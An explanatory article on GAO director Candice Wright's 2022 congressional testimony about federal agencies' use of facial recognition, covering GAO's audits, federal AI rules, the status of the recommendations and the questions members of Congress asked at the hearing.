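# Candice N. Wright's Testimony to Congress on How Federal Agencies Use and Manage Artificial Intelligence

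## Wright, the GAO and the rules on federal use of AI

Candice N. Wright is a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. On June 29, 2022, she testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology about agencies' use of facial recognition technology, software that turns a photo of a face into a mathematical template and compares it with others. Her statement covered this one kind of artificial intelligence (AI), while GAO's findings on how agencies manage AI more broadly come from its audit reports, some of them Wright's, and from her colleagues' testimony. In most of that work, GAO judges agencies against rules that Congress, two presidents and the White House budget office have written since 2019.

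### From audit to testimony

GAO is part of the legislative branch, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* describes it as "the audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress". Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. Most audits start with a request from a committee or a requirement in law, but the comptroller general can also open one on his or her own authority.

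That is how GAO came to produce *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of the AI rules that bind federal agencies. The auditors worked on it from November 2024 to September 2025. They read five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, then interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce and at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies in memoranda how to manage AI, declined to meet them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also declined but sent written comments. Government auditing standards require enough evidence to give the findings "a reasonable basis", which auditors may lack if an agency withholds information they need.

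When auditors find a shortfall, they usually write a recommendation, a numbered action that GAO asks an agency to take. The agency sees a draft and can object. GAO then tracks each recommendation but cannot enforce it. A December 2023 audit of agencies' AI work produced 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and two rejected one recommendation. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35.

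GAO's influence depends on agencies choosing to act and on Congress, which controls their money. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report*, published in November 2026, credits the office's work with $62.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2026, by GAO's own calculation. About $10.1 billion of that depended on Congress voting to take back loan funds that the Department of Energy was not expected to use.

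A hearing presents the findings to the people who have that vote. The GAO witness submits a written statement and delivers a shorter oral one. In the official record of Wright's hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2023), her oral statement is three pages long and her written statement more than twenty. GAO publishes such statements as its own products. For example, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the acting head's April 2026 statement asking a Senate subcommittee for money, has a GAO report number and a summary page, as an audit report does.

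The witness therefore speaks for GAO. Each finding in a statement is based on documents, interviews and an internal review, but a director's personal view of facial recognition, or of what Congress should ban, would have no such support. GAO also has a political reason to keep these views out of testimony, because members of both parties cite its work against agencies and each other, and they would stop if its directors used testimony to argue for their own policies.

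### Wright and her team

Wright has worked at GAO since 2004. As a director in its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, she oversees work on federally funded research, intellectual property and the commercialization of technology.

Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in fiscal year 1996, and GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002. GAO set up Wright's team in January 2019. Later that year, the National Academy of Public Administration examined six types of scientific support for Congress and found gaps in four. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) records 49 staff on the team in 2019 and projects 175 for 2025, including 42 PhDs. The team briefs members of Congress at short notice, sometimes within 24 hours, and writes two-page explainers on new technologies. It also produces two longer kinds of report. An audit examines a federal program and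 can end in recommendations to a named agency. A technology assessment explains a technology and its likely effects, and lays out policy options that no one is required to respond to.

Wright's work on AI includes the 2022 statement and a framework for assessing US competitiveness, published in May 2026, for which she and GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, are the contacts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the factors behind a country's strength in AI into science and technology, human capital, governance, and economy. An analyst first chooses which outcomes matter, such as influence over global technical standards, then picks indicators, analyzes the data and drafts policy options. GAO leaves the ranking of countries to whoever applies the method. The framework covers the nation's overall AI capacity, not whether individual departments keep track of the AI they run.

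### The rules since 2019

Federal agencies get their AI rules from laws, executive orders and OMB memoranda. A law is binding until Congress changes it. An executive order directs the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it. OMB memoranda contain the practical details, including most of the deadlines.

In February 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13859, mainly to promote AI research. His Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set common principles for how agencies design, buy and use AI. It also introduced the AI inventory, a list of an agency's AI use cases, which are the particular applications it uses, plans or tests. In the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The act called for OMB guidance and an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration. It also directed the Office of Personnel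 Management (OPM), which sets policy for the civilian workforce, to identify the skills needed for government AI jobs. A companion law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, provided for a White House coordinating office and an outside advisory committee.

Congress added three more laws in 2022. The CHIPS Act, enacted in August, dealt mainly with semiconductor manufacturing. A training act enacted in October was meant to teach federal staff, especially purchasing staff, what AI can do and where it is risky. The Advancing American AI Act, enacted in December as part of the annual defense authorization, made the AI inventory a requirement of law, so it no longer depended on a president's order.

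President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was far larger than earlier federal rules on AI, with more than 100 requirements for agencies. OMB implemented much of it through two memoranda. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered governance and risk, including the role of the chief AI officer, the official each agency must name to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. M-24-18, issued in September 2024, covered purchasing.

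In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden order through Executive Order 14148. A second order that month, Executive Order 14179, called for an AI action plan and a revision of OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. In April OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22, respectively. The tone changed more than the requirements. The new memoranda stress faster adoption, but agencies still had to have a chief AI officer and compile an inventory.

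In July 2025, the administration released the action plan and issued three more orders, on permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and what it called "woke AI". The last of these, Executive Order 14319, requires that the AI models agencies buy put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first. The order left OMB to explain how purchasing officers should apply that test, which OMB did in memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025.

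Agencies' present duties on the four subjects that GAO's audits return to most often are these:

- **Strategies.** Agencies had to write an AI strategy and release it to the public by September 30, 2025.
- **Inventories.** Each agency prepares a list of its AI use cases every year. OMB collects and reviews the lists, and agencies publish them with some exceptions.
- **Chief AI officers.** Every agency that the rules cover must have one.
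- **Workforce.** Most of the duties fall on central bodies. OMB must provide AI training, for instance, and OPM has had to work out how job rotations between agencies could bring in more people with AI expertise.

M-25-21 added a requirement that each agency have a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Each of these duties covers a different set of agencies. Some apply only to the 24 large agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 (the CFO Act agencies), which GAO often surveys as a group.

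### Ninety-four requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the September catalogue, is the closest thing to an index of all this. Wright did not lead it. Its contact is Kevin Walsh, a director in the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, which has audited government computing in one form or another for more than 40 years. GAO's work on AI is spread over at least two teams, so a finding about inventories or chief AI officers may well be Walsh's rather than Wright's.

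Walsh's team counted 94 requirements in force as of July 2025, drawn from 14 documents. The count includes only requirements that had work still outstanding or recurring and that applied across the government or affected all of it. It excludes everything in the rescinded Biden order. The total of a hundred-odd requirements for that order covered everything in it, regardless of status or scope, so the lower figure of 94 does not show that the burden had shrunk.

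Only some of the duties on the list belong to individual agencies. Many of the others fall to a few central bodies, which must supply the guidance, standards and training that everyone else depends on.

| Body | Main duties in GAO's catalogue |
|---|---|
| OMB | Issue guidance on inventories and AI management; review the inventories; provide templates and training |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Set up the National AI Initiative Office; support the interagency and advisory committees |
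| Department of Commerce | Appoint the National AI Advisory Committee; develop technical standards and a framework for managing AI risk |
| General Services Administration | Run the AI Center of Excellence; help agencies share what they know about buying AI |
| National Science Foundation | Review a scholarship program that leads AI graduates into public service; fund a network of AI research institutes |

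Under this arrangement, one late OMB memorandum can put every agency behind schedule, and an auditor then has to decide whose failure it was. GAO had encountered this problem in its December 2023 audit, when it found that agencies could not write plans to follow OMB's guidance on acquiring and using AI because OMB had not yet issued it.

Ten oversight and advisory groups sit above the agencies. The oldest, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, dates from 1976. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, followed in 1993, and several of the other groups are its committees or subcommittees. Their mandates are similar. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the White House formed in 2018, advises on research priorities across agencies. A subcommittee formed two years earlier acts as its operating arm and is also supposed to report each year on the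 unclassified AI that the government uses. The catalogue describes these roles but does not assess whether ten groups are too many or whether agencies meet the 94 requirements. GAO examines agencies' compliance in separate audits.

### GAO in late 2026

GAO has had no permanent head since the end of 2025. Gene Dodaro, comptroller general since 2010, retired after 52 years at the agency, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting comptroller general since December 30. In November 2026 the White House put forward Eric Ueland for the job. Ueland is deputy director for management at OMB under Russell Vought, who once said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

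Much of the dispute is about procedure. A commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to send the president at least three names. In an op-ed quoted by Bracken (2026) in *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*, former comptrollers general Dodaro and Dave Walker said that Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the committee in charge, had asked for nominees to come to him instead. James Lankford, another Republican on the committee, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but doubted that it had followed the whole spirit. At his hearing on November 19, Ueland promised to "call it as I see it" and argued that his time at OMB would be an asset.

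His critics take the opposite view. They worry about AI oversight because OMB writes the memoranda that GAO uses to audit agencies' use of AI, and GAO also audits OMB. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused OMB of refusing to cooperate with GAO's auditors. The AI catalogue gives one example, OMB's refusal of a meeting, but that review began under Biden and ended under Trump.

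The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. A day earlier, 540 former GAO employees had written to the committee's leaders, warning that if one party comes to see the office's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate had yet to vote, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in the new year. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping Ueland out of the single vote to confirm a batch of nominees, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had already committed a Democratic majority to a bipartisan selection (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

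Whoever takes over GAO will inherit a plan for 2027 to 2032 that the office released in October under Brown. One of its goals is to assess how the government uses and oversees AI, including the risks, the country's competitiveness and whether AI policies and regulations work. GAO also plans to hire specialists in AI and data science faster. It needs them because departures have hit its own IT unit hard, as Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

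## The 2022 statement on facial recognition

Wright's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), her written statement for the June 29 hearing, summarizes three earlier GAO audits. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) covers airports and other ports of entry. The other two are both titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). The one published in June covers law enforcement, and the one published in August covers the 24 CFO Act agencies. Wright signed only the August report, jointly with Gretta Goodwin, a director in GAO's Homeland Security and Justice team. Goodwin alone signed the June report, which is the source of the statement's main criticism, that agencies did not know which systems their employees were using.

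### How facial recognition works

A search starts with a probe, which is a photo or a still from a video. A matching algorithm compares the probe's template with that of another photo and calculates how similar the two are.

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks their phone by looking at the screen. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that looks for one face in a gallery of stored photos. The FBI's main system, for example, searches more than 40 million photos and returns a list of candidates that investigators can use as leads.

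Both kinds of search can produce false positives, which match two different people, and false negatives, which miss a true match. According to GAO, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) measured both errors in January 2018 on photos from 24 flights. When the software searched a gallery, it made false matches 0.023% of the time and missed 21.8% of true matches. In one-to-one comparisons, the rates were 0.014% and 8.4%. A traveler whom the software misses gets a manual check, but a false match in a criminal investigation can lead investigators to an innocent person.

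Accuracy also depends on the algorithm and the person's demographic group. GAO noted that in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, tested 189 algorithms and found large gaps in accuracy by sex, age, and race or national origin. A few of the one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

### What the privacy laws require

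The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies collect, disclose and use personal information in a "system of records", a group of records that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier. An agency that creates or changes such a system must publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice describes the data, the people it concerns, its routine uses, and how those people can review and correct their records.

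The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct privacy impact assessments, which are analyses of how a federal system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information. Agencies must publish these assessments if practicable.

OMB officials told GAO that privacy requirements generally extend to systems that contractors or others run on the government's behalf, which could include facial recognition companies. They also said that when an agency procures technology from a company or a state, it must assess the privacy implications if the technology handles personal information. An investigator who uploads a suspect's photo to an outside service may therefore create legal duties for an agency that does not know about the upload.

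### The survey of 24 agencies

For the August 2021 report, GAO asked the 24 CFO Act agencies about their use of facial recognition in fiscal year 2020. Eighteen used it. Sixteen used it for digital access, including 14 that let employees unlock their work smartphones with it. Many of the 14 told GAO that the feature was built into the phones and that they had not required it when buying them. Eight of the 18 reported using facial recognition only for digital access, so the total of 18 is a poor measure of how many agencies were searching for people.

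Six departments used facial recognition to generate leads in criminal investigations: Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, the Interior, Justice and the Treasury. Five agencies used it for physical security. Health and Human Services, for instance, had software that searched live camera feeds for people on watchlists and alerted guards when it found one.

An agency can run searches without owning a system. Three departments had access to systems owned by 29 states and seven localities. Federal employees could sometimes log in themselves but otherwise had to ask the owner to run the search. The FBI's examiners could log in to one state's system but relied on officials in 20 other states to search theirs.

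Six agencies used commercial systems. GAO counted eight systems in total, counting each one once for every agency that used it, so the total includes Clearview AI four times and Vigilant Solutions twice. Clearview AI compares a photo with publicly available online images, about 3 billion of them at the time, according to the company. Homeland Security used it to identify victims and perpetrators in child exploitation cases.

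Ten agencies planned to expand their use of facial recognition through fiscal year 2023, mostly by adding new systems. GAO counted a plan only if the agency had taken a step such as signing a contract or requesting money. These plans are the statement's best evidence for Wright's remark at the hearing that the technology "is not going away".

### The survey of law enforcement agencies

The June 2021 report used a separate survey, and its figures cannot be added to those from August. GAO surveyed 42 agencies whose officers can make arrests and carry firearms. Many are parts of larger departments, so the June survey counted the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as separate agencies, while the August survey counted the whole Justice Department once. GAO also told the 42 agencies to leave out phone and computer log-ins, and it asked about their use of other organizations' systems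 from April 2018 through March 2020. These differences help explain why ten agencies in the June survey had used Clearview AI, compared with four in the August survey.

Fourteen of the 42 agencies used facial recognition in criminal investigations and also used non-federal systems. Thirteen of the 14 had no way to track which non-federal systems their employees used. The exception, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was still building its process, which included a list of approved technologies and log-in sheets for supervisors to check.

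Officials at one agency first told GAO that their employees did not use non-federal systems. The agency then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. GAO does not name the agency or suggest that anyone meant to mislead its auditors. Even a poll may miss some searches. At another agency, field staff had to answer from memory, and officials could not promise a complete list.

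In her oral statement, Wright said that "multiple agencies had to poll their employees" and discovered use that they had initially denied, according to the hearing record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Her narrower written statement describes two agencies that polled staff, only one of which had denied any use. The written version matches the June audit and is safer to cite.

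Headquarters could easily have missed these searches. Ten agencies had used commercial services on free trials, and some of them never signed a contract. In one case, the US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on its own free trial with a company. The Park Police would have had to ask separately to learn whose software had processed the photo.

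An agency that does not know which systems it uses cannot assess their risks, because the risks differ from one system to the next. ICE's privacy assessment shows what an agency would need to find out:

- whether the photo is encrypted on its way to the system's owner
- whether the owner keeps the photo or shares it
- whether the owner has safeguards for storing personal information
- how accurate the system is, using evidence such as NIST's tests.

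No one can check any of this without the name of the system. A breach of facial data is more serious than a stolen password because people cannot change their faces.

The Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) criminal investigators said that they did not track these systems because they did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said that governing a system's use was the owner's job. That is reasonable for the database's security, which the owner controls, but the federal agency still decides whether to send a photo there. GAO replied that federal internal control standards call for agencies to monitor their operations continuously. It asked only for a way to know which systems employees used, not a log of every search. Seven of the 13 agencies called this feasible or raised no specific concerns, and the other six did not comment.

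GAO identified risks from untracked searches. Wright's statement does not document a leaked photo or a wrongful arrest that resulted from one, though agencies with no records would have had trouble identifying such cases.

### How reliable the surveys are

Every agency answered both surveys, so neither has sampling error, but GAO relied heavily on what agencies reported about themselves. During the August survey, one agency warned that it could not list every system it had accessed. GAO told it to concentrate on systems covered by a written agreement, an approach likely to miss free trials and informal requests. To check the answers, the auditors compared responses across the two surveys and searched federal contract and grant databases, which are likely to miss the same kinds of access.

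The surveys did not cover all uses. The August report covers only unclassified systems. The public version of the June report leaves out details that agencies considered sensitive, including how much they used Clearview AI. GAO also excluded inspectors general from the June survey after their council said it knew of none that used facial recognition. The inspector general at Health and Human Services began a Clearview AI pilot in September 2020, and a Treasury inspector general bought a different system that December. Both dates fall after the survey period, so the council may have been right about that period. Still, the counts are best read as minimums for 2018 to 2020.

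### Airport checks

In the statement, GAO judged the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) more favorably than CBP. TSA began pilot tests in 2017 to see whether facial recognition could verify travelers' identities at security checkpoints. GAO found that the pilots included privacy protections consistent with Homeland Security's principles. The news site HSToday reported that the auditors in Atlanta saw signs in English and Spanish and TSA staff answering travelers' questions. But the tests were small, and GAO considered it too early to assess TSA's compliance fully.

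CBP was already operating on a much larger scale, and by May 2020 it had used facial recognition to check more than 7 million departing travelers at 27 airports. Before each flight, its system builds a gallery of photos of the listed passengers. A camera at the gate photographs each traveler, the system searches the gallery for a match, and the airline's staff see only whether it found one. US citizens can ask for a manual check instead.

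CBP's privacy notices were often poor. At the Las Vegas airport in September 2019, GAO found a sign at one gate stating that CBP kept citizens' photos for up to 14 days and a sign at another giving the correct limit, 12 hours. A third gate had been using facial recognition for about two months without any sign. The signs instructed travelers to see a CBP officer or a gate agent if they objected, but officers were not usually at the gates.

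Airlines and airports generally supply the cameras, and CBP forbids them to keep the photos or use them for their own business. CBP can check that they comply by auditing them. As of May 2020, it had audited one of its more than 20 airline partners and had no plan for auditing the rest. Wright told the subcommittee that CBP "had not conducted audits" of its partners, which leaves out the one audit mentioned in her written statement.

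### The recommendations since 2022

The August 2021 report made no recommendations. The 2020 report made five to CBP, and Wright's statement covers the three on privacy. By February 2022, CBP had carried out the one on the content of its notices and had started on the other two, which concerned signs and audits.

GAO closed both recommendations as implemented after CBP sent it documents in December 2022. CBP had conducted one partner assessment in fiscal year 2020, assessments at five locations in 2021 and four assessments in 2022, and it planned four more for 2023. GAO had asked CBP to develop an audit plan and begin carrying it out, so GAO could close that recommendation before CBP had assessed every partner. At four or five assessments a year, CBP would need at least four years to assess each of the more than 20 airlines once.

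The remaining two recommendations concerned performance. CBP implemented one, which was to alert officials when the system performs poorly. The other was to make a plan to meet CBP's own target of photographing 97% of departing travelers. CBP dropped the target because it could not require airlines to photograph everyone, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The June 2021 report made 26 recommendations, two to each of the 13 agencies that did not track non-federal systems. The first was to start tracking these systems, and the second was to assess their risks. Twelve agencies agreed with both. The Postal Service agreed only in part with the first, because its inspectors already tracked some systems. By April 2022, three agencies (the Secret Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Food and Drug Administration) had a tracking mechanism, but none had assessed the risks.

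By March 2026, agencies had carried out 17 of the 26 recommendations in GAO's June 2021 report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, according to the report's status list. GAO had closed four others as no longer valid, and five remained open.

| Agency | Tracks non-federal systems | Has assessed the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | Yes | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration | Yes | Yes |
| Postal Inspection Service | Yes | Yes |
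| CBP | Yes | Yes |
| FBI | Yes | Yes |
| Marshals Service | Yes | Yes |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Yes | No longer valid |
| IRS Criminal Investigation | Yes | No longer valid |
| Park Police | Yes | No longer valid |
| Capitol Police | Yes | No longer valid |
| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Yes | Open |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Partly addressed | Open |
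| DEA | Partly addressed | Open |

GAO marked four recommendations "no longer valid" because the agencies said they had stopped using non-federal systems or had no plans to use them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, canceled its only subscription.

A "yes" in the tracking column usually means that GAO has seen a policy or a recording tool, which is weaker evidence than a check on whether investigators use it. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security got its "yes" for an August 2025 policy that has its chief technology officer review facial recognition technology and keep a record of what has been reviewed. GAO is still monitoring whether that record will include the systems employees use.

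ATF and the DEA are part of the Justice Department, which issued an interim policy in December 2023 requiring its agencies to track facial recognition systems. The department then put the final policy on hold. Nearly five years after the audit, both agencies told GAO they were waiting for the department's direction before writing their own policies. The FBI and the Marshals Service, also part of the department, set up their own tracking in 2022, before the interim policy.

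## What members of Congress asked Wright in 2022

The subcommittee met by video for just under 90 minutes. It also heard from Charles Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Arun Ross, a Michigan State University professor who works on biometrics, the automated recognition of people from their faces, fingerprints, voices and other traits. Four members asked questions, and each asked Wright at least one. Most of the discussion was with the other two witnesses and covered encryption, technical standards and the ethics of privacy.

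### What the members wanted

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the hearing, thought facial recognition had become much more accurate across demographic groups and wanted to move on to privacy. He favored building privacy protection into the technology. For example, a camera can ignore features it does not need, and software can encrypt a face template so that no other system can read it. This would prevent an employer from linking a photo taken at a psychiatrist's office to its own identity checks.

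Less than a week before the hearing, the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion. Foster warned that states trying to criminalize medical care might use biometric data to prove where someone had been.

Jay Obernolte of California, the senior Republican, worried about covert data collection and consent, and about how Congress might respond. He said a "draconian approach" would prevent useful applications, such as the Ukrainian defense ministry's use of Clearview AI to identify Russian attackers and the dead, and police use of a tool called Traffic Jam to find victims of sex trafficking. As a state legislator, he had seen bills that would have effectively banned facial recognition. He preferred to rely on NIST's research and standards.

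Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the full House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, submitted a written statement. Her position was the closest to GAO's work because she said Congress's responsibilities included monitoring agencies' own biometrics programs. She did not take part in the questioning, according to the committee's transcript.

### Thirteen of 14 agencies

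Obernolte questioned Wright first. He told her he had been "very alarmed" to read that 13 of 14 agencies lacked complete information about their own use of facial recognition, but after reading further, he concluded that most of this use was "people using facial recognition technology to unlock their own smartphones". He asked whether future surveys should separate that kind of use from searches of other people's data.

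Wright agreed that the distinction was important but corrected the premise, saying that the agencies had not known which non-federal systems their employees were using to search for faces for law enforcement and similar purposes. She suggested that headquarters perhaps "didn't really have a good sense" of what regional and local offices were doing.

She was right. Obernolte had apparently combined two surveys, which put different questions to different agencies and happened to produce the same number.

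| | June 2021 report | August 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies surveyed | 42 that employ law enforcement officers | The 24 CFO Act agencies |
| Unlocking work phones | Excluded | Included, and the most common use |
| Meaning of "14" | Agencies that used facial recognition in criminal investigations and also used non-federal systems | Agencies that let employees unlock work phones with their faces |
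| Agencies not tracking non-federal systems | 13 of the 14 | Not a finding of this survey |

Phone unlocking cannot account for any of the 13 because the survey for the June 2021 report excluded it. Obernolte also referred to 14 surveyed agencies, but GAO had surveyed 42.

The mistake was easy to make because Wright's written statement covers both surveys and gives the two figures of 14 a few pages apart. It omits the fact that the June survey excluded phones, which is in an appendix to the June report. Members also had less time than usual to read because some of the testimony had come in late. Foster apologized for this at the start but did not say whose testimony was late.

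Investigators at the 13 agencies were sending photos of other people to outside systems. Obernolte's reading makes GAO's most serious finding close to trivial, because an agency has little reason to keep track of employees unlocking their own phones.

Obernolte's question about future surveys was sensible, and GAO had already done what he proposed. The August 2021 report sorts agencies' uses by purpose, with digital access in one category and domestic law enforcement in another. Wright did not tell him this, or mention that there were two surveys and that the one he was quoting left out phones. Obernolte said "OK" and went on to his next point. The transcript doesn't make clear whether he had understood the correction.

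Romine later gave him a better reason for the distinction. Romine said the privacy risk comes from the context in which an organization uses the data, so a photo collected for one purpose can carry a completely different risk when someone uses it for another.

Gizmodo, a technology news site, described Wright's reply as the first of many corrections she had to make. That overstates it, since she made only one other, a mild one about existing law. The article also said the 13 agencies did not know how often employees used facial recognition. GAO had asked whether they tracked which systems employees used, a much less demanding standard.

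### Purchasing as a checkpoint

Obernolte then suggested using procurement, and asked whether an agency wouldn't have to go through the purchasing process to get facial recognition from a company. Wright replied that some agencies had contracts, but others had used state or local systems or had tried commercial ones during a test period. GAO was already studying how law enforcement agencies acquired commercial systems and what privacy requirements they set, and she deferred the rest of her answer to that work.

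GAO's existing evidence suggests that purchasing controls would catch only some of the agencies' use of facial recognition. The Postal Inspection Service had a free trial with Vigilant Solutions for about ten months in 2017, according to the June 2021 report. The FBI got access to state systems through memorandums of understanding.

According to the hearing charter, a background paper by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Clearview AI's federal contracts since 2020 totaled only $584,047. The company had also offered free trials to individual police officers until a May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued under an Illinois biometric privacy law. The settlement ended one way to use Clearview without going through procurement, but it did not affect searches on state systems.

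The charter also bears on the Postal Inspection Service's argument that a system's owner should govern its use. Clearview AI, which the service had used, let each customer's administrators decide who got access. It did not audit individual users or searches, so nobody was monitoring them unless the agency was.

### What the law requires

Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, began by asking whether any federal law requires agencies to track their use of non-federal facial recognition. In response, Wright discussed the Privacy Act, the E-Government Act and OMB's view on systems run by contractors.

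Wright's reply was accurate but did not quite answer the question. None of the rules she described requires an agency to keep a list of the outside systems its employees use. GAO based its own case for tracking on internal control standards. She could have said more plainly that GAO knew of no law specifically requiring tracking, but that an agency can hardly meet its privacy duties without it.

Bice then asked whether agencies were doing the privacy assessments and publishing the results so that other agencies could learn from them. Wright said GAO had seen "a mix", and that an agency unaware of a system had probably not assessed it. She did not address publication. Some of the missing assessments came later. According to GAO's status list, the Secret Service published one on its use of other agencies' systems in September 2024, and CBP gave GAO one on two commercial systems that November.

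Bice asked whether it would help if Congress required assessments periodically. In her second, milder correction, Wright said that the E-Government Act already calls for assessments, but that the extent to which agencies do them "really varies". She suggested that GAO could look into it and took no position on a new law, which kept her within GAO's role. She also didn't address whether assessments should be periodic. Her written statement describes a duty to assess but no schedule for repeating the assessments, so Bice's proposal might have added to existing law.

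Finally, Bice asked what harm could result when agencies fail to track. Wright first cited accuracy, since poor images or unreliable data could send investigators after a useless lead or make them miss a good one. She then raised consent, asking whether people had any say in how others captured and used their photos. Her last concern was data security, and she noted that cybersecurity had been on GAO's list of high-risk areas for many years.

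Wright's example of a bad match was about wasted police time and left out the person wrongly matched. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a later report for which she was the contact, cites at least six cases in the press since 2019 of people falsely arrested because of inaccurate biometric matches, all of them African American. GAO does not attribute these arrests to federal agencies.

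Romine made a related point to Obernolte in the second round. He said an organization can harm people's privacy without a security breach, by using their biometric data in ways they did not expect. Wright's point about consent therefore matters even when data is secure, since an agency could encrypt all its photos and still misuse them.

### The cost of identity fraud

Foster asked Wright only one question, which was whether anyone, at GAO or elsewhere, had added up the federal losses that better identity checks might prevent. Fraudsters had used false identities to take tax refunds and pandemic unemployment benefits. Foster had sponsored a bill, the Improving Digital Identity Act of 2021, to modernize how Americans prove who they are, partly by building on the biometric databases that states already hold.

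Wright said this had not come up in GAO's recent work and that she was not aware of a figure. None of the three audits behind her statement dealt with fraud losses, so she had no basis for even a rough estimate. She offered to follow up, and Foster said he would ask her for the record what such a survey would cover. The published hearing record contains no written reply.

### What Congress could do

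Ed Perlmutter, a Colorado Democrat, asked Wright what Congress could do to give people a little more privacy. After buying an iPad holder in a shop, he had been flooded with advertisements for them, and he felt that either big business or big government was looking over his shoulder.

This was the most open question Wright got. She said Congress could first hold agencies accountable for what information they collect, why they use it, and how they store, share and destroy it. It could then consider which uses "should be permitted or restricted", though she did not name any of either kind. She said it was "all about tradeoffs" between privacy on one side and convenience and security on the other.

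Ross, answering the same question, explained why someone has to draw up such lists. If two organizations transform the same person's biometric data in different ways, nobody can link the two sets. That protects privacy, but it may stop agencies from working together when they have good reason to. The technology can allow or prevent the link, and Ross thought legislation should specify when each is acceptable.

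In the transcript, Wright described GAO's recommendations to agencies, which could carry them out without a new law. She did not recommend legislation to improve the tracking of biometric technologies, although Evans reports that she did in *Congressional Hearing Update*, written for the law firm Blank Rome. GAO had found an adequate tracking process at one of the 14 agencies it examined, whereas Evans writes that most agencies had them.

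Wright did not speak again after that exchange. Bice asked all three witnesses what worried them most about biometric technology, and only Ross and Romine replied. Near the end, Perlmutter wondered aloud whether Congress should create a right to privacy by statute. He told Wright that she and the technologists could act if Congress gave them clear direction, which somewhat misjudged her job as an auditor. He then gave his remaining two minutes to Foster, who asked Romine about cell phone manufacturers.

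### From the hearing to legislation

The members did not agree on a new bill. Obernolte rejected disclosure, a popular remedy, arguing that nobody reads the terms they accept when they install software. He wanted Congress to define the harms it was trying to prevent, and he ranked government misuse high among them because of the state's coercive power. He expected the discussion to continue for a couple of years.

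Foster and Johnson hoped to make progress through bills already in Congress. Foster was helping to negotiate with the Senate over the America COMPETES Act, a large House research bill that included the committee's NIST for the Future Act. The NIST provisions would have the agency define terms such as privacy and consent for biometric systems and write performance standards for high-risk ones. Johnson also promoted a bill that had passed the House in May and would support research on privacy-enhancing technologies.

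The biometrics provisions became law within six weeks of the hearing, as part of the CHIPS Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117–167*, 2022). Congress directed NIST to set up a research program to support benchmarks and voluntary technical standards for biometric systems, including facial recognition. Another section covers performance standards for federal biometric systems.

Nextgov's *NIST gets reauthorization in $350 billion House tech bill* (2022) described these provisions in February, more than four months before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have been their source. They also address a different problem from the one Wright brought to the subcommittee. Better standards help an agency judge a system it knows about, but agencies still had to carry out GAO's recommendations for headquarters to know which systems their investigators were using.

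In the law, Congress asked GAO to report within 18 months on how biometric identification affects historically marginalized communities. GAO published the report in April 2024, about ten weeks after the deadline. This was the report that cited the six false arrests. GAO found little data on these effects, so it relied on interviews with 44 stakeholders, including researchers, advocacy groups, vendors and federal officials. The interviews can show what kinds of harm and benefit occur, but not how common they are.

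The report comes closer to answering Perlmutter's question than Wright did at the hearing. GAO lists five options for policymakers, including comprehensive privacy laws or guidance, risk-based regulation, and better training for people who use the technology, but does not recommend a particular bill.

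## Audits of AI inventories, chief AI officers, workforce planning and generative AI

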